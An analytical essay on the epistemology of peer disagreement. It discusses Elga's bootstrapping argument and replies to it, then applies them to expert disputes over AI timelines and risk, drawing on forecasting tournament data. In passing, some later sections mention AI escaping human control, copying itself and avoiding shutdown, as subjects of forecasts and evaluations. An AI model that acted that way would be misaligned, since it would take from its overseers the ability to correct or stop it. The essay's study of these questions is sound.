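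Fabienne Peter objects that Solomon's apparent mistake may really be yours. Lee suggests that Enoch could reply by distinguishing your position from a bystander's. A bystander who hasn't tasted the mousse has only two conflicting verdicts from equally good judges and should not favour either. But you have tasted it, and from your position the evidence shows that Solomon is wrong.

Lee thinks this reply fails because you can see that you are fallible and that Solomon thinks you are the one who is wrong. Your fallibility alone is a weak objection, since someone who is wrong in three disputes out of ten is fallible but still right to favour her own verdicts. The symmetry between you and Solomon is a better objection, because you already believed that he was as likely as you to be right if you disagreed, and his confidence that you are wrong is what you would expect in a disagreement.

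Enoch's starting point also doesn't establish his conclusion. How far you should demote Solomon depends on how confident you remain that he is wrong once you know that he disagrees. If you are only 50% confident, you have no reason to demote him at all. You have to judge this from your own perspective, but you can judge from that perspective that you are as likely to be wrong as he is. Enoch therefore needs a further reason why you should remain more than 50% confident that Solomon is wrong.

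Against someone who simply finds it acceptable to demote a friend by comparing lists, Elga has little more to offer than the intuition that it is absurd. Bogardus, himself a defender of equal weight, says the bootstrapping argument would lose much or all of its force without our intuitions about particular cases. In one of his cases, taken from Richard Feldman, two people with equally good eyesight look out at the same quad. One seems to see a person in a blue coat there, and the other sees nobody. Most of us think that neither should simply trust their own eyes. Titelbaum's objection to investigations that can't count against you gives Elga some support from outside the debate about disagreement, but someone who finds Enoch's view natural may not accept that objection either.

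### Treating yourself as a thermometer

Roger White took up the same issue in 2009 by asking whether you should regard yourself as a kind of thermometer. You treat someone else as a thermometer when you use her beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. If you treat your own beliefs the same way, a disagreement resembles a conflict between two instruments, and it seems you can't favour your own reading unless you had some earlier reason to think it more accurate. Elga says something very similar about the races. White explores the difficulties of viewing yourself this way and suggests that the consequences may not be as bad as they seem. Enoch, who speaks of "truthometers" instead, denies that you can regard yourself as merely an instrument.

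People do look at some of their own beliefs this way. In an example that Elga takes from Christensen, Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk but perfectly confident of his driving. He does not take that future confidence as a sign that he will be fit to drive. It is harder to look at your current beliefs this way, because you don't normally notice that you believe something and then infer that it is true.

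At the racetrack, though, you can easily treat your impression as a reading that may be wrong. You know that the finish looked to you like a win for A, and you can ask how often such impressions are correct. With fierce pain, there is no similar gap between how things seem and how they are. The crime statistics case lies in between. You can treat your conclusion this way, but you can also go back to the studies, and Kelly and Elga disagree about whether what you find there may count in your favour.

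Elga asks you to set aside only your reasoning about the disputed question. You can do this without falling into the scepticism that worries Enoch, because you can still use the rest of what you believe to estimate how reliable you and your friend are. If you had to treat all your beliefs as uncertain readings at once, you would have nothing left to check them against.

### Feeding conclusions back into the argument

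In 2010, Weisberg proposed a general explanation of what is wrong with bootstrapping. He was writing about cases like that of Roxanne and her fuel gauge, but a steadfast thinker might hope to use his explanation too. Weisberg compares Roxanne's reasoning to generalising from a small or biased sample. His rule, No Feedback, is roughly that if your evidence does not make a conclusion probable enough on its own, you may not support the conclusion with claims you inferred from that evidence.

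At the racetrack, your evidence is the two lists and your memories of how the finishes looked. Suppose you infer from this evidence that you were right about each of 100 disputed races, with 70% confidence in each verdict. No Feedback might then seem to stop you from using these verdicts to conclude that you have the better record. If so, you could remain steadfast about every race and still avoid the result Elga calls absurd.

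This combination is hard to make sense of. If you are 70% confident in each verdict, you must still expect to have been right in 70 of the 100 races. You could avoid thinking that you probably have the better record only if you held very strange beliefs about how your errors are related. For example, you might think there is about a 59% chance that you were right in exactly 49 races and a 41% chance that you were right in all 100. These beliefs are coherent, and they make your friend more likely to have the better record, but nobody would have a reason to hold them about a series of horse races.

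No Feedback doesn't really exclude the conclusion that you have the better record either. If your evidence makes it 70% likely that you were right about each race, and your errors are largely independent, the same evidence already makes that conclusion very likely, so you don't need to feed anything back into the argument. If the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, it probably didn't support 70% confidence in the individual verdicts.

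You could more easily refuse to conclude that you are the better *judge*, since you may have been right more often only because you stood nearer the finishing line. But you knew where you were standing without looking at the lists, so Elga already lets you count that circumstance too. If you have nothing to go on except how the finishes looked, you can't explain your better record this way, and it would be arbitrary to deny that the record is evidence of better judgment.

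Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp argued in 2013 that Weisberg's blanket ban is unwarranted and that a more modest restriction is enough. They drew on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, where Clark Glymour used "bootstrapping" to name a respectable method. Scientists often use one part of a theory to calculate a quantity from their observations, then use the result to test another part. Glymour required that some possible observations would have counted against the hypothesis under test.

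A requirement like Glymour's would rule out the reasoning of Roxanne and of anyone who gives every verdict extra weight because it is her own, much as Titelbaum's ban on no-lose investigations does. But it might permit the reasoning of the judge in Kelly's Case 8, because the evidence could have supported her friend in most of their disputes. If it had, Kelly would expect her to conclude that her friend was the better judge. So the milder rule allows for the total evidence view, but it does not help anyone who wants to be 70% confident in their own verdict in every dispute.

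### Where the extra confidence comes from

If you are more than 50% confident that you are right after a disagreement, either you expected beforehand to be right in most such disagreements or you didn't. Suppose you always expected to be right in 70% of your disagreements with a friend. When one arises, you should be 70% confident that you are right. The disagreement alone gives you no reason to expect to be right more often than that, so you have not bootstrapped. But by Elga's definition your friend was never your peer, and even on the equal weight view you should favour your own verdict. The dispute with Jack is a case of this kind once you take your personal information into account.

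Suppose you expected to be right in only half of your disagreements, but became 70% confident when one arose. Something must have raised your confidence. If it was the heat or your friend's drinking, you can appeal to Elga's refined view. If it was the strength of the shared evidence, you need Kelly's account of how you can recognise what that evidence supports. If it was only that the verdict was yours, you have to give up the extra confidence or accept that you can discover you are the better judge by comparing lists.

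A steadfast thinker could avoid this choice by rating himself above other people from the start. Elga's argument would not count against him, because he would only be applying a rating he already had. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how we should rate the judgment of forecasters, dentists or gossipy neighbours, and he leaves that question for later. Someone who overrated himself without reason could be criticised for that, but not for bootstrapping.

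## Disagreement among experts about AI

Elga does not discuss AI, so applying his argument to AI forecasts extends his work. Many of these forecasts concern events that may be years or decades away. Until then the forecasters, like the two friends at the racetrack, have no official result to check.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed two people with a dispute of this kind. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo is an author at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at around 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence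 in 2027.

Erdil traces most of the difference to the software-only singularity. On this hypothesis, better AI systems would do much more research with the same computing power and roughly the same data, and would use it to build still better systems, until perhaps ten years of progress took six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in it. He says he also disagrees about it with Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

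### Bootstrapping with forecasts

Suppose you share Kokotajlo's view, and until now you have considered Erdil a peer on the future of AI. You think his 20% is far too low, so you conclude that he is a poor judge of how fast AI will improve. When he gives 2040 as his date for full automation, you discount it because of his first answer. When he then estimates the risk that AI will escape human control, you give his view almost no weight. Someone who shares Erdil's view could use the same answers to dismiss Kokotajlo, though neither of you has learned how any of these forecasts turned out.

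Disputes about AI are also less independent of one another than disputes about races. If Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mostly because they disagree about whether there will be a software-only singularity, then ten disputed forecasts may all depend on that one disagreement, just as the two friends might disagree about a whole afternoon of races because one of them has mixed up the jockeys' colours. Even someone who rejects Elga's conclusion should then be hardly more confident of having the better record than of being right about the software-only singularity.

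You can sometimes spot a bad forecaster without taking sides. A participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Those probabilities are inconsistent whatever happens with AI, so trusting these forecasters less because of them is not bootstrapping.

### Lewis's defence of modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further than Elga. Lewis argues that on nearly every question your credence should depend almost entirely on what your peers and superiors think, and that your own conviction should count no more than any one peer's.

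His main example has two perfect peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed all their reasons and still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, an outsider who knows only these figures and that the two are peers, should settle on 0.6. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose the evidence is equally likely to support 0.8 or 0.4. Adopting Adam's figure gives a squared error of 0.16 half the time, or 0.08 on average, while 0.6 always gives 0.04. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should reason as Oliver does, since the right credence can't depend on which of them you are.

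Adam might object that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver has not. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his interpretation of the leaves, so using them to adjust the average would count them twice. This is a good reply to someone who gives his own verdict extra weight because it is his. Kelly would say that if only Adam read the leaves correctly, the two credences are not equally good summaries of the evidence.

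Lewis also asks anyone who dismisses a group of experts, "How are you better?" If economists have a poor record of prediction, you have no advantage unless your own record is better. If ideology biases them, it may bias you too, and they still know more economics. If you have an argument they haven't considered, you can publish it and see whether they change their minds.

In the comments on the essay, Lewis argues against demoting peers because they disagree. When a peer rejects a claim that you think certain reasons support, he says, you should lose confidence in those reasons, not in the peer. He gives the example of a crank who thinks there are no more real numbers than natural numbers and infers from the disagreement that mathematicians are fools. He argues that people who demote dissenters predictably do worse than people who doubt their own reasons. His argument depends on how well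 demotion works, whereas Elga's objection would stand even if demotion happened to work well. Lewis accepts that, on AI, he would have to move towards the field's more sceptical researchers even if their arguments did not persuade him, though he would weigh how much each person knows about the field.

A critic in the same discussion considers someone who denies an obvious truth, such as that if a, then a. The critic asks why this mistake would be a reason to trust her less on the next question but not on this one. Lewis answers that nearly everyone else accepts such truths, and their agreement counts against her. *How modest should you be* concludes more generally that the reasons bearing directly on a question should sometimes affect your credence, even if only by affecting whom you count as a peer or superior. This is close to Kelly's case for demotion, and it leaves unresolved the same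 difficulty with using a disputed judgment to rate the person who disputes it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, has a stronger reply. He argues that modesty makes you ignore evidence about yourself. You may have studied common biases, practised making calibrated forecasts and seen your results improve, but if you are modest, you treat yourself as just one more person who thinks their methods are good. Yudkowsky points out that many people who are dreaming don't know it, so if you ignored everything that distinguishes your state from theirs, you would have to assign a probability of around 33% to being asleep now.

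This is an objection to the most extreme kind of modesty, but not to Elga's refined view, which lets you consider anything you knew about yourself independently of the disputed reasoning. Practice at forecasting could favour you much as Lackey's personal information does. You would still need grounds for thinking that the practice worked, and Lewis says he sees no record of effective altruists and rationalists, the communities he was addressing, outperforming experts in the experts' own fields. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests that Lewis and Yudkowsky's disagreement is partly about whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm in those communities.

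Yudkowsky describes spending two months writing a lesson on how to avoid throwing good money after bad. His colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still advised him to improvise a session with volunteers and see what happened. When someone taught the lesson, it failed badly. Yudkowsky concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became more hesitant to disagree with her. The failure gave him a reason to change his rating of her that the disagreement alone could not have given him.

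### What a result changes

In Elga's example, two friends disagree about who won a race and have no photograph of the finish. Once a forecast has come due, however, it can be checked against the result. If you trust a rival less because of resolved forecasts, you are not bootstrapping, since the results could have favoured the rival.

A single result may not tell you much, though, because an event that was given a 20% chance can happen without refuting the forecast. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is 55%, against Erdil's 20%, and you initially find the two forecasts equally credible. If there is no explosion before 2029, your credence in Erdil's forecast should rise to 64% (0.80 ÷ 1.25). If there is one, your credence in Kokotajlo's should rise to 73% (0.55 ÷ 0.75).

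The largest attempt to collect such results began in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked alone and in teams, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

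Four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less so if they were seeking confirmation on questions that couldn't embarrass them for a long time. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts only about the distant future. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments, and 51% of the experts dropped out.

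*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller follow-up project in 2023 that focused on AI. It brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

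Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. Their firmness also doesn't show that they were bootstrapping. They may never have counted each other as peers about AI, in which case the equal weight view did not require them to converge.

### The scores so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

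| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results give you some reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI. But progress on the four tests tends to be correlated, so four misses may reflect one mistake. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to bring them closer to the truth about AI.

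More recent results about AI are similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October.

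Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including his own, so this comparison is less controlled than the tournament, whose organisers fixed the questions in advance. It still counts somewhat in Kokotajlo's favour, because Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. To rate Kokotajlo above Erdil on these grounds, you would also need to know how Erdil did on comparable questions. An earlier interview by Patel opened with a segment titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil seems to have shortened his timelines since then.

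The scores also show a weakness in Lewis's case for averaging. He points out that if people's errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses has a typical error one tenth as large as that of a single guess. But if the errors of every pair of guessers have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has about 71% of the error of a single guess. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone made the same mistake about the pace of AI. Even so, the tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though no better than extending past trends.

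### From near-term accuracy to long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions, such as AI benchmarks, and their views on long-run risks, such as extinction. Short-run accuracy could still be relevant, because nobody knows yet which long-run views are right. But you can't settle the dispute by siding with the best short-run forecasters, since they disagree about the long run too.

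Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups in the 2023 project disagreed about much that benchmarks don't measure, including how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

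Fast progress can therefore affect your estimate of the risk without changing your opinion of anyone's judgment. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. If recent progress makes that arrival more likely, they have a reason to raise their forecasts even if they don't think the experts are better judges.

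The participants in the 2023 project also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

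### Whether the forecasters are peers

Under Elga's definition, whether someone is your peer depends on how likely you think they are to be right if the two of you disagree. People who disagree about AI risk may judge this differently even before they compare forecasts. The sceptics in the 2023 project tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group put more weight on such arguments, and on the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. Like Ann and Beth, each side could expect the other to go wrong about AI because of these linked disagreements. Yet both groups said they would learn a good deal if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, so they did treat some people's opinions as important evidence.

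Erdil and Kokotajlo look more like peers. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected, including that the world needs a serious plan whichever of them is right. If each considers the other equally likely to be right, then under the equal weight view both should give up their confidence that their own forecast is better. Elga's rule concerns the probability of being right, not how to combine two forecasts, so it does not imply that they should adopt 37.5%, the simple average of 20% and 55%.

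When estimates are far apart, the method of combining them matters a great deal. The ordinary average of the 2023 groups' opening medians, 0.10% and 25%, is about 12.6%. Converting the probabilities to odds and taking the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally large at any level, gives about 1.8%. Both methods give the groups equal weight, but the first result is about seven times the second.

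Giving two pictures of the future equal weight also does not require you to believe in a compromise between them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) includes a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the normal technology view and *AI 2027*. You could be 50% confident in each view and still think a mixture of them unlikely, just as you can be unsure whether A or B won a race without thinking they tied.

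With more than two forecasters, you also have to decide whose opinions to include. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and a panel drawn from elsewhere might have given different figures. Whether AI causes extinction depends partly on weapons and politics, so machine-learning researchers are not the only relevant experts. Lewis's advice to follow the plausible experts leaves this choice open. You are bootstrapping again if you choose experts because their unresolved forecasts seem sensible to you, and then become more confident because they agree with you.
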